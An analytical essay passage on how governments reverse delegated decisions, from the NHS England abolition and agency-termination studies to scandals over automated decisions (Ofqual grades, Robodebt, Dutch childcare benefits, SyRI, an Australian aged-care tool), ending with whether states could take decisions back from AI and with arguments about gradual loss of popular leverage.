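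If the bill becomes law, ministers will gain NHS England's functions. The health secretary will also be able to intervene in NHS trusts and direct the local boards that buy care, according to Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* (2026). Hoddinott points out that such powers fit badly with Burnham's promise to devolve public services, and that his government may later have to undo some of them.

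Ministers have dropped two other changes. UA.News' *Cooper retains Healthwatch England*, citing The Guardian, reports that Cooper will keep the body that represents patients after MPs from several parties objected to its abolition. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) states that the body that investigates safety failures will keep its current legal status. Both organisations report on how well the NHS works, a task that benefits from independence from ministers.

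### How often governments abolish agencies

Three memorable cases don't show how common reversals are. Two American political scientists counted how many federal agencies had closed, which is the nearest thing to a base rate, but they reached very different answers.

Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), traced 175 agencies that existed in US government departments in 1923 and found that only 27 of them (15%) had disappeared by 1973. That was about half the rate at which American businesses failed. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), found that 62% of the agencies the federal government had created since 1946 had ended by 1997.

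Much of the gap arises because Kaufman and Lewis counted different agencies. Kaufman began with a list of agencies that existed in 1923, so he missed every agency that opened after that and closed before 1973, including many that Franklin Roosevelt set up to deal with the Depression and the Second World War. Many of the agencies on his list had also already passed the years when they were most likely to be closed. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his count includes the ones that closed early.

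An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A government creates ten agencies every year, of which six close after five years and four never close. After 50 years it has 230 agencies, 200 of them permanent and 30 short-lived. A researcher who lists those 230 and comes back 50 years later will find that 13% have closed. If she instead follows the 500 agencies that the same government creates during the second 50 years, she will find that 270, or 54%, have closed by the end.

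The number of closures also depends on the definition of closure. Kaufman counted an agency as surviving if it had been moved or renamed but had kept its identity. With a stricter definition, he would have counted more closures. His figure is the better guide for a long-established body such as a central bank, and Lewis's is better for a newly created one.

Neither count measures how often decisions return to elected politicians. The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled air fares and routes. When it closed at the start of 1985, airlines were setting their own fares, and no politician had gained the power to set them. A decade later, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage. Congress had already repealed many of the rules, and most of what remained went to another appointed body, the Surface Transportation Board. The counts also miss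 reversals like the British standstill of 1935, when ministers took back a decision but the board remained in place. The termination rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of reversal.

Lewis also found that an agency is more likely to close when its political opponents gain power, which suggests that elections do affect appointed bodies. *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), by Oliver James, Nicolai Petrovsky and colleagues, found a similar pattern among Britain's executive agencies, which carry out much of central government's work. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created. Missing performance targets did not make closure more likely, and the replacements performed no better. Ministers' tendency to close their predecessors' agencies is another possible explanation for the end of NHS England, which a rival party had set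 up and a new health secretary could abolish to make his mark.

### Decisions that politicians left where they were

Some failures to take a decision back are more informative than the successes, because politicians had both the legal power and an obvious reason to use it. Members of the British Parliament used to vote on their own pay. After a scandal over their expenses in 2009, they gladly handed the decision to an independent authority. In 2015 the authority raised their salaries from £67,060 to £74,000, while the government was holding down pay for most public employees. The party leaders had all opposed the increase, and Parliament could have passed a law to stop it, but MPs would have had to start voting on their own pay again, and the rise went ahead.

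Liz Truss's promise to review the Bank of England's mandate failed in a different way. She made it while campaigning to become prime minister in 2022, as inflation rose above 10%, but once she took office, her chancellor confirmed that the Bank would remain independent. Investors soon began selling British government bonds in response to his tax cuts, and a challenge to the Bank would probably have alarmed them further. In Greece, a lender's power similarly kept the 2015 referendum from returning economic policy to elected politicians.

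### Conditions for a reversal

The two completed British reversals had four things in common, and the abolition of NHS England shares most of them:

- **Legal power.** Parliament or a minister could take the decision back by an ordinary vote or order, without anyone else's consent.
- **A visible failure.** People outside government could see that something had gone wrong and connect it with the appointed body.
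- **A political gain.** Politicians expected to do better by making the decision themselves than by leaving it where it was.
- **A workable alternative.** Someone else had the staff, records and knowledge to take over, at a cost the government could bear.

These conditions are more useful if they also separate the reversals from the failures. The table applies them to six British cases.

| Case | Legal power | Visible failure | Political gain | Workable alternative | Did the decision return? |
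|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor Law Commission, 1842 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Poor Law Commission, 1847 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit scale, 1935 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 1936 |
| MPs' pay, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bank of England, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| NHS England, since 2025 | Yes | Yes, though people dispute its cause | Yes | Partly | Not yet |

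The law and the visible failure were present in all six cases, so they explain little of the difference between them. The political gain explains most of it. The Commission in 1842 and the pay authority in 2015 were unpopular, but party leaders preferred to let someone else decide. Blame avoidance can therefore explain why politicians leave a decision delegated as well as why they delegated it.

A fair test of whether politicians stood to gain from a reversal would use evidence from before the decision, such as polls on whom voters blamed or complaints from a government's own MPs, because inferring the gain from the reversal itself is circular. The MPs' complaints in 1935 meet this standard. The evidence on NHS England is weaker because it consists mostly of what ministers said when they announced the change.

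The speed of a reversal seems to depend most on what alternative is available. A government can change a rule within weeks but may need years to take over running a service. In 1935 ministers only had to restore old payment rates, which local officials still had on file. Abolishing NHS England means moving thousands of people and all their work, and the plan had still not become law after 20 months, though it was largely unopposed.

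Two of the cases also depended on people inside the system. Mundy was a guardian of the workhouse he complained about, and Parker and Chadwick had worked for the Commission they helped to discredit. NHS England's staff would bring its knowledge into the department if they stayed. Software can keep records of what it did, but it cannot decide to complain to an MP. How people have stopped automated decisions is a separate question.

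### How far three British cases can be trusted

Cases chosen because a reversal happened can show that reversal is possible and suggest how it happens, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. The failures in the table help, but they were also selected, and a researcher who looked through every British public body since 1834 would probably find many unpopular decisions that nobody tried to take back. There are also too few cases to tell whether all four conditions are necessary, or whether any set of them is enough.

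Elected politicians can take decisions back unusually easily in Britain. A government with a Commons majority can normally pass its laws, and no court can strike down an Act because it abolishes an independent body. If a reversal is slow and difficult in Britain, it should be at least as hard in most other democracies. But a method that works in Britain may fail in a country where several institutions have to agree.

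In the United States, a president's opponents need both houses of Congress and enough votes to overcome a veto before they can change the law that governs an agency. An expiry date may therefore matter more there than in Britain, because those who want the arrangement to continue have to get it renewed. Congress ended the base closure rounds by not authorising another one. Politicians may not use the opportunity, though. The Poor Law Commission also had an expiry date, and Parliament renewed it several times before letting it expire. Monetary policy in the euro area would be far harder to return to politicians, because the European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that every EU member state would have to agree to change.

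In 2010 Poland separated the office of prosecutor general from that of the justice minister, to keep politicians out of criminal cases. The Law and Justice party won a majority in October 2015, and by March 2016 it had used an ordinary law to merge the two offices again, which returned control of prosecutions to an elected politician. The minister could now intervene in individual prosecutions, including those of his opponents, and the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, criticised the concentration of power. A reversal restores voters' influence over policy only if they can still remove the people who carried it out, and a government that controls prosecutions can make that harder.

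## How were automated government decisions stopped?

Between October 2019 and August 2020, England, Australia and the Netherlands each stopped using a method of deciding cases that had harmed large numbers of people or that a court had found unlawful. England's exam regulator had used a statistical formula, Australia's welfare agencies had divided people's yearly income by 26, and Dutch officials had applied a harsh repayment rule. None of them used anything like a modern language model. The closest thing to AI was a model the Dutch tax authority used to pick benefit claims to check. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) describes it as an algorithm that "self-learned" from earlier claims.

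These cases are still useful evidence about AI. The systems settled or steered thousands of individual decisions, as AI benefit software would, and people fought them with lawsuits, protests, press stories and parliamentary questions. Anyone who wanted to stop an AI system would probably start with the same methods. But a simple rule is easier to challenge. An Australian with her payslips and a calculator could work out why her debt was wrong, which she might not be able to do with a more complicated system.

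### England's exam grades

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. Students still needed grades, above all for A levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, wanted the results to follow a similar pattern to those of earlier years. The exam regulator, Ofqual, tried to achieve this with a method it described in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

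Teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject. Their grades were generous, and using them would have raised the share of A levels given the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting results. For most classes it kept the ranking and calculated the grades from the school's past results.

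Suppose that in recent years 10% of a school's chemistry students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. This year's class has 20 students, whose earlier exam results were similar to those of previous classes. The model gives the class two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds, and the teacher's ranking decides who gets which. The student ranked third gets a B, even if her teacher predicted an A and was right. The model would give more high grades to a class with better earlier exam results than previous classes, but it could not account for one student who had improved a great deal since those exams.

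The method worked badly for small groups. When a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both the current class and past results, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades. Small classes are more common in private schools, so critics said the method favoured the better off. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups, and that better-off students had lost slightly more at the top grades. Both claims can be true because Ofqual's analysis grouped students by neighbourhood poverty, not school type.

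Three weeks before the results, Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) publicly explained that adjustments would depend on each school's past results. There was some criticism but little public anger until 13 August, when students saw their own grades. Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reported that 39.1% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed, nearly all by one grade. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that only 2.26% were higher.

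Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But a student with two Bs and a C still fell short of a university offer of three Bs. Students demonstrated outside the education department in London, some of them chanting obscenities about the algorithm, and Conservative MPs complained to their own government. On 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual gave way. Students ultimately received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level*.

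The exam protests made ministers give up the stable grades they had asked for, whereas the protests of 1935 reversed benefit cuts that ministers had not fully intended. The Scottish government's decision to abandon a similar method on 11 August also helped the students, because English students with calculated grades would have competed for university places against Scottish students who had kept their teachers' grades.

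On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The algorithm had done roughly what ministers asked for, though "mutant" implied that it had gone wrong by itself. The head of Ofqual had resigned the day before, and on the day of the speech the government announced that the education department's most senior civil servant would leave, but Williamson, the minister, kept his job for another year. It is hard to credit Johnson's excuse with saving him, because experiments have produced mixed results on whether people accept such excuses, and Johnson made this one more than a week after the government had backed down.

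### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it believed had earned more than they reported. Entitlement to a benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme therefore used *income averaging*, which spreads a person's earnings evenly across the fortnights in the period.

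Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year she earns $26,000. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
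| Benefit she received | $500 | None |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she could have had on that assumption | $50 | Not relevant, as she made no claim |

Averaging makes it look as though she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a demand for $5,850 when she owes nothing. The method gives the right answer only if someone's earnings were steady, which is rare among people who move on and off benefits.

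The recipient could disprove the debt by producing old payslips, sometimes from several years before. If she had lost them or never saw the letter, the scheme kept using the average. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves and could require employers to hand over wage records. The scheme saved staff time by shifting the burden of proof to the recipient.

According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry into the scheme concluded that people in government knew from the start that it was inconsistent with social security law. Lawyers in the social services department had said so in late 2014, before ministers approved the plan. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals decided in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, because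 an appeal would have gone to a court, whose ruling could have ended the scheme. Officials instead dropped those individual debts and kept sending letters to everyone else. In 2018 a private law firm also advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it.

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, brought the first court challenge over her debt in early 2019, but the government cancelled the debt before the court could rule. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for another woman, Deanna Amato. The government conceded that averaging alone could not establish that Amato owed money, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt invalid with the government's agreement. A week earlier, the government had told staff to stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

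The government took longer to return the money. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and settled a class action, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in parliament in June. Officials had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *‘Freight train of misery’* (2023). The settlement included $112 million in compensation, and most of the $1.2 billion often given as its total was refunds and cancelled debts.

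The Labor party promised an inquiry, won the May 2022 election and set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The commission reported on 7 July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It found that some officials had kept the legal problem out of the proposal that went to cabinet, and that some had later misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme.

The commissioner also criticised ministers. Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister, had given evidence that officials told him averaging was an established practice. The commissioner rejected this "as untrue". She also found that Stuart Robert, the minister in charge when the scheme collapsed, had defended it with statistics "which he knew could not be right". Both quotations come from *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. Shorten was a Labor minister who had campaigned against the scheme, so he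 chose the most damaging passages, but the words are the commissioner's. Morrison rejected the findings against him, and Robert said that as a cabinet member he'd had to defend cabinet policy.

Consequences for individuals have come slowly. In 2024 an official inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. In June that year the national anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, but it reversed that decision in February 2025 after an independent review. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further $475 million, because evidence from the royal commission had allowed their lawyers to reopen the settlement.

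Robodebt is poor evidence that politicians automate decisions to escape blame. Morrison said in early 2015 that he wanted to be a tough "welfare cop", which suggests he expected credit for chasing debts. Ministers also spent years defending the scheme's accuracy instead of blaming the software.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software decided much less. The state pays part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents have to pay the rest and prove that they did. The tax authority, which runs the benefit, read the law as "all or nothing". Suppose parents received €10,000 for the year and should have contributed €1,500, but could document only €1,300. On this reading, they owed back the whole €10,000. According to the Venice Commission, some families had to repay around €30,000 for one year, and the demands could cover five years.

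The tax authority used a risk model to choose whom to check. The model sorted applications by how suspicious they looked, and because citizenship was one of its indicators, it flagged people of foreign origin for closer scrutiny. Officials then applied the rule. NL Times reports that the tax authority later scrapped the model because of its discriminatory effect.

But the people who designed the benefit wanted it to work like a machine from the start. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused. *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the report of the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, summarises the argument. The office had so many payments to make that it had to operate "als een machine" (like a machine), and exceptions would be sand in the wheels. A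 government can therefore remove human judgement from a decision even when people still do the work.

The pressure increased in 2013, after journalists revealed that a gang had been bringing people into the country to claim benefits and leave again. The tax authority set up a special team, which assumed that 80% of the parents in a suspicious group were cheating. In its best-known case, the team stopped payments to the clients of a childminding agency but found no fraud. Officials also labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which meant they could not repay in instalments. The label was unjustified in 94% of those cases, often because nobody had recorded any evidence for it.

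Parents who went to court usually lost. Some won at first, but the tax authority appealed to the country's highest administrative court, a branch of the same Council of State, and the judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The tax authority's chief legal adviser wrote an internal memo about the problems that year, but parliament did not get the full text until December 2020. Lawyers, journalists and a few MPs, among them Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept raising the issue. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that officials had to consider whether a repayment was proportionate.

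The wording of the law had not changed, so it is hard to see why the judges could read it this way in 2019 but not in 2012. This particularly struck the inquiry committee, which wrote that the harsh practice did not follow inevitably from the law. It blamed the courts along with the tax authority, the ministries and parliament.

The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) takes the more favorable view that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work. However, they worked very late. Uijlenbroek (2020), in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, dates many parents' troubles to between 2010 and 2015. He ran the tax authority from 2017 to 2020, so he had some reason to place the worst of it before his tenure. But if he is right, most of the damage was several years old when the court acted.

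The inquiry committee published its report on 17 December 2020. On 15 January 2021 the prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologised and the government resigned, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party came first in that election, on 17 March, with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The same four parties formed the next government, again under Rutte, in January 2022.

### The ruling against SyRI

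Dutch opponents of another system won much faster, and without proving that it had harmed anyone. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", let public bodies combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how it worked. An agency replaced people's names with codes and linked their files, which could cover 17 kinds of data, including housing, taxes and debts. A risk model then gave points for suspicious signs, and more points for rarer signs. If the total passed a threshold, analysts looked at the person's file and the ministry could send a "risk report", which allowed an agency to investigate.

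The Dutch government had used SyRI in five projects since parliament gave the system a legal basis in 2014, all in neighbourhoods the government regarded as problem areas. People whose data was in the files usually didn't know that SyRI was using it.

Civil rights organisations sued in March 2018, and the main trade union federation joined them. They called SyRI a dragnet that used deep learning. The government said it was only a "simple decision tree", but would not show the court the model or its indicators, because fraudsters might adapt. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that SyRI did not use deep learning, and accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. The government lost because nobody outside it could check the system, so neither the judges nor the people whose data it used could tell whether it singled out the poor or people with an immigrant background.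 On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life and had no binding effect.

The government's secrecy hurt its case, and the judges did not need to understand the model to rule against it. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about complicated software. But the judges refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data.

The government gave up little by losing the case. In April the junior minister responsible, Tamara van Ark, told parliament that she would not appeal. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020) gives her reasons: no projects were running, no agency had applied to start one for some time, and SyRI had not proved useful against fraud. She wanted to develop a replacement with better safeguards.

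The wider practice of linking files also continued. In May 2020 the claimants cited the judgment to oppose a new data-sharing bill, in Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020). The bill still became law and took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships that deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering and complex care cases, and the Government of the Netherlands promises strict conditions in *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The law therefore differs from SyRI, but it shows that a court ruling against one system does not prevent a government from building another.

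### Why the exam grades fell in days and Robodebt took years

| Case | Time from first harm to reversal | Who forced it | Was there a human alternative? | Who took the blame | What elections contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | 4 days (13 to 17 August 2020) | Students, parents, schools and the government's own MPs | Yes, teachers' grades were on file | The prime minister blamed the algorithm, and two senior officials left | None took place |
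| Robodebt | More than 4 years (2015 to November 2019) | Two women who sued, and their lawyers | Yes, but checking wage records took staff time | Ministers and senior officials | Two elections changed nothing, and a third led to the royal commission |
| Dutch childcare benefit | About 9 years (2010 to October 2019) | Parents, lawyers, journalists, MPs and finally judges | People already applied the rule, and had to apply a milder one | The tax authority, ministries, parliament and the courts | The prime minister's party won again |
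| SyRI | About 5 years from the first project under the law (2015 to February 2020), with no proven harm | Civil rights groups and a court | Yes, ordinary fraud checks continued | The legislation, more than any person | None visible |

The most obvious difference between the exam grades and Robodebt is that the students all got their results on the same morning. They could discuss them with friends and with teachers who had predicted higher grades. Robodebt letters went out over several years to people who didn't know each other, implying that they had made a mistake or lied. Many must have believed it, or paid because they could no longer find their payslips.

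The visibility of the harm can't be the whole explanation. Robodebt was national news by January 2017, but it ran for almost three more years, even though victims collected their stories on a website, the ombudsman investigated, and a Senate committee recommended suspending it. The public could see the harm about as clearly as it could see the exam results in 2020, so something else must have kept the scheme going.

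Money is the most likely reason ministers kept the debt scheme going. They had counted the recovered debts as savings in the budget, so stopping would have left a shortfall. Each debt that officials collected also added to what they would have to refund if they ever admitted the method was wrong. That gives a government a reason to continue even after it begins to have doubts. Restoring the teachers' grades embarrassed the British government, produced higher grades than it wanted and caused some trouble for universities, but it didn't require paying back hundreds of millions.

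The students also had a deadline, because universities were filling their places that week. An appeal that succeeded in October would have come too late for most of them, as would a court ruling, so they put all their pressure on ministers, who could act in a day. The Australian government, by contrast, could wait for each claimant to sue and then cancel her debt.

The victims' identity probably mattered too. Students who lose university places have parents, head teachers and local MPs to speak for them, and many of those parents vote for the governing party. Australian ministers seem to have thought that pursuing welfare recipients was popular, and they may have been right. This is an inference from how the two governments behaved, as no survey compared the two groups' influence, though it fits the older British cases, in which leaders took a decision back only when they stood to gain by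 it.

The Dutch cases suggest that the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on what people ask the court to do. Parents in the childcare scandal challenged their own repayments one at a time, and each defeat made the next case harder to win. The SyRI claimants challenged the legislation itself and won a judgment in less than two years. Robodebt ended soon after lawyers got a court to rule on its method. Like the British reversals, these four cases are known because somebody succeeded, and other unfair automated decisions may still stand because the victims never found each other or a lawyer.

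### What elections contributed

Elections did not stop any of the four. Australia's governing coalition won in 2016 and again in May 2019 while Robodebt was running. It gave up the scheme six months after the second victory because it was about to lose in court. Dutch voters voted in 2012 and 2017, while the all-or-nothing rule was in force, and again in 2021, after the rule had ended.

The 2021 result doesn't mean that Dutch voters were indifferent to the scandal. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and the main parties agreed that parents should get compensation, so a vote against Rutte would have changed little on that issue. Some voters rewarded the MPs who had exposed the scandal. Omtzigt received more than 340,000 personal votes, and a new party he founded won 20 seats in 2023 but lost them all two years later.

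Elections did more in Australia, though only after the scheme had ended. The coalition had refunded the money but resisted a royal commission, which began only after a change of government. The commissioner could compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and answer questions in public. Their disclosures led to investigations of officials and to most of the compensation the victims have won.

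## Could a government take decisions back from AI systems?

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a general law on automated decisions, and the Australian government accepted the recommendation. Before producing a bill, the government gave another piece of software, the Integrated Assessment Tool, the final say over how much help older people get at home. The tool follows fixed rules, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, so it is simpler than modern AI, but the dispute over it is a useful recent test of whether people can take a decision back from a computer.

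### An Australian tool that staff could not overrule

Human assessors collect information about an older person's needs, and the tool converts it into a funding level. On 1 November 2025, assessors lost the power to change the result. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove this power in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. Appeals offered little help because a reviewer could only order a new assessment, after which the tool would set the funding level again, according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026).

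Families, assessors and advocacy groups made hundreds of complaints. The national ombudsman began to investigate the complaints but not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Figures in Aged Care Guide show that reviews varied or set aside 132 results and upheld 92, so 59% of these reviews went against the original result. This isn't the tool's error rate, because people with a wrong result are the most likely to ask for a review. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the things that too often speed up older people's decline.

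Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed a letter asking for human oversight. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to let assessors override the tool again, and the Senate backed a Greens motion to abolish it, as the Australian Physiotherapy Association's *APA welcomes Senate commitment to end automated decision-making in aged care* records. By early September 2026 the government had made a partial concession. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the change covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". Chaney, an independent, was promoting her own bill and so had reason to play down the concession. Even by her account, people took back part of the decision in about ten months.

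### Ministers, claimants, courts and rivals

When governments have taken decisions back in the past, a politician usually had to answer for the decision, and the people it had hurt could see the harm. It also helped if those people had a legal way to challenge the decision, if a rival politician stood to gain by changing it, and if someone else could do the work. If AI did most of a government's policy work, some of these conditions would be more likely to hold than others.

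Politicians would probably still have to answer for decisions delegated to AI. In February 2026 an independent MP asked Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Parliaments can ask such questions no matter how much of the analysis software does. But the answers could get worse, because a minister whose officials no longer understand a policy can only repeat the system's explanation of it, and may not know if that explanation is wrong.

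People harmed by AI would be much easier to find when it administers a policy than when it helps design one. Older Australians could see that their support had shrunk while their health got worse, whereas nobody would be told if an AI system left a more generous option off the minister's list. Even in administration, AI might hide harm by giving each claimant a different, plausible reason for refusal. But a charity could also use AI to look for patterns in thousands of refusal letters, which would have helped the isolated people who received Robodebt demands.

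Legal challenges also work better against administrative decisions made by AI systems than against their advice or drafting. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells Australian officials that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. If that authority is missing, a claimant can challenge the decision in court. A court can also strike down a law or regulation for its content or for how the government made it, but it is hard to sue over a briefing paper that persuaded a minister.

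Rival parties gain more from criticising automation than from ending it. The Labor party condemned Robodebt, but in office it removed the assessors' power to override the tool. Ruston, who wants to restore that power, was social services minister in Robodebt's last months. A party that promises human judgement in opposition doesn't have to pay for the staff until it is in office. If both main parties come to count on the savings from AI, neither has much to gain by switching it off.

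In aged care, assessors were still visiting older people, so the government could return some decisions to them without first hiring and training anyone. A fully automated ministry would not have that advantage.

### How Britain lost its grip on energy policy

British energy policy is the best-studied case of a government that wanted control back but lacked the staff to exercise it. The government sold the gas and electricity industries in the 1980s and early 1990s and left supply to the market. In 1992 it closed the Department of Energy, which Kuzemko's *Business, Government and Policy-making Capacity* describes as the government's main source of energy expertise. A division of the trade department took over its work. Much of the technical knowledge ended up in Ofgem, an independent regulator set up in 2000.

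Kuzemko (2011), in *UK Energy Governance in the Twenty-first Century*, traced what happened to the government's remaining knowledge of energy. By 2003 the number of people working on energy policy was at "an all time low". The energy minister appointed that June, Labour's fifth since 1997, was also responsible for telecoms and the post. Most of the officials Kuzemko interviewed had trained in market economics, not energy. One adviser told her that a single executive had largely designed the rules of the new electricity market, and that nobody left in the department understood those rules after the executive moved to Ofgem.

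This caused little trouble while energy was cheap and plentiful. Then Britain began to import more of its gas, prices rose, and a 2006 dispute between Russia and Ukraine raised fears about supply. Politicians wanted to act but found that the government knew too little about what was happening or what to do. It created a new energy department in 2008 and passed two Energy Acts in under two years, but was still searching for solutions in 2011. It dissolved the department in 2016 and largely recreated it in 2023 (UKERC, *Back to the Future with Another Department for Energy*, 2023).

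The UK government relied on the energy companies it was supposed to steer. It sent officials to learn from them how the markets worked, and at times paid the companies for data it needed to make policy. In *Energy depoliticisation in the UK*, Kuzemko (2016) concludes that handing energy to markets and experts left the state able to do little more than send market signals and make temporary interventions.

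Parliament always had the formal authority to change energy policy, so this case is good evidence that a legal right to decide isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that lost capacity was the main obstacle, because many officials and ministers still believed in markets and might have left them alone even with a full staff. Kuzemko doubts that Britain would have met all its energy and climate goals if the government had had more capacity. The government also recovered a fair amount of capacity within about four years.

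It could do so because people who understood energy still worked at Ofgem, in universities and in the companies. A ministry that had relied on AI for 15 years might find few such people anywhere. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* argues more generally that once AI replaces human expertise, the loss of skills and the money already spent make it harder to take the task back. Unlike the executive who left for Ofgem, the AI could stay at the ministry and explain its rules to new staff at any time, but someone would still have to be able to tell whether the explanation was right.

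### How many people would it take?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ministry makes a million benefit decisions a year and a trained official needs 20 minutes for each. That is about 333,000 hours of work, or about 222 officials working 1,500 hours a year. Ten times as many decisions would require about 2,220 officials.

Neither number is large for a national government. Britain had about 430,000 civil servants in September 2020, so even 2,220 people would have been about 0.5% of that workforce. A government that badly wanted the decisions back could afford the salaries.

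The delay is harder to deal with. If the ministry switched the system off when it had no trained officials left, and then took nine months to recruit and train 222 people, 750,000 claims would be waiting on their first day. Each official can settle 4,500 claims a year, so new claims would occupy all 222, and clearing the backlog within a year would take another 167. Many claimants need the money that week, so a minister would probably keep a faulty system running while she looked for staff.

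Automation can also increase the number of decisions. Once a check costs almost nothing, a ministry might check every claim ten times a year instead of once, which turns a million decisions into ten million. It could go back to one check a year and manage with 222 people, but only if the benefit still worked with annual checks. Britain's Universal Credit, for example, changes each month with the claimant's earnings, and officials would struggle to run it by hand.

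That kind of calculation doesn't work for policy design. Kuzemko's executive was one person, and the ministry may need only a few dozen people who know why a disability has to last 12 months before it counts and what happened when someone last changed the rule.

### Would a government still have to give way to protest?

So far this assumes that a government wants to take its decisions back, or that voters can pressure it to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this pressure could weaken as the state came to need its people less. If AI produced most of the economy's output, the state could live on taxes on AI profits, and a strike would cost it little. If machines did most of the policing, there would be fewer officers who could refuse an order. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it grew.

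They add that the obvious remedy, state support paid for by taxes on AI, could make this worse, because people who had lost their wages would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

Their main comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. Research on whether oil makes governments less democratic is divided. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Following countries over time suits this question better, because oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil.

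Oil states also test only the part of the argument about taxes, because they still need workers and soldiers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's revenue, and in February 1979 the army stopped defending his government. This fits what Kulveit and colleagues say about that need, but no oil state can show what happens once it has gone. Oil also lies under the country that taxes it, whereas the profits from an AI system that replaces workers in Portugal may go to a company in California. Many governments could lose their income tax revenue without gaining a new source of money.

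The older protests don't fit the argument well either. The unemployed people who marched in South Wales in 1935 and the students who protested in London in 2020 paid little tax, and the state hardly depended on their work. Ministers gave way largely because their own MPs were hearing from angry constituents. That kind of pressure can work as long as politicians can lose elections. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a state that didn't need its citizens would lose little by weakening those elections too, but that is a claim about a later stage.

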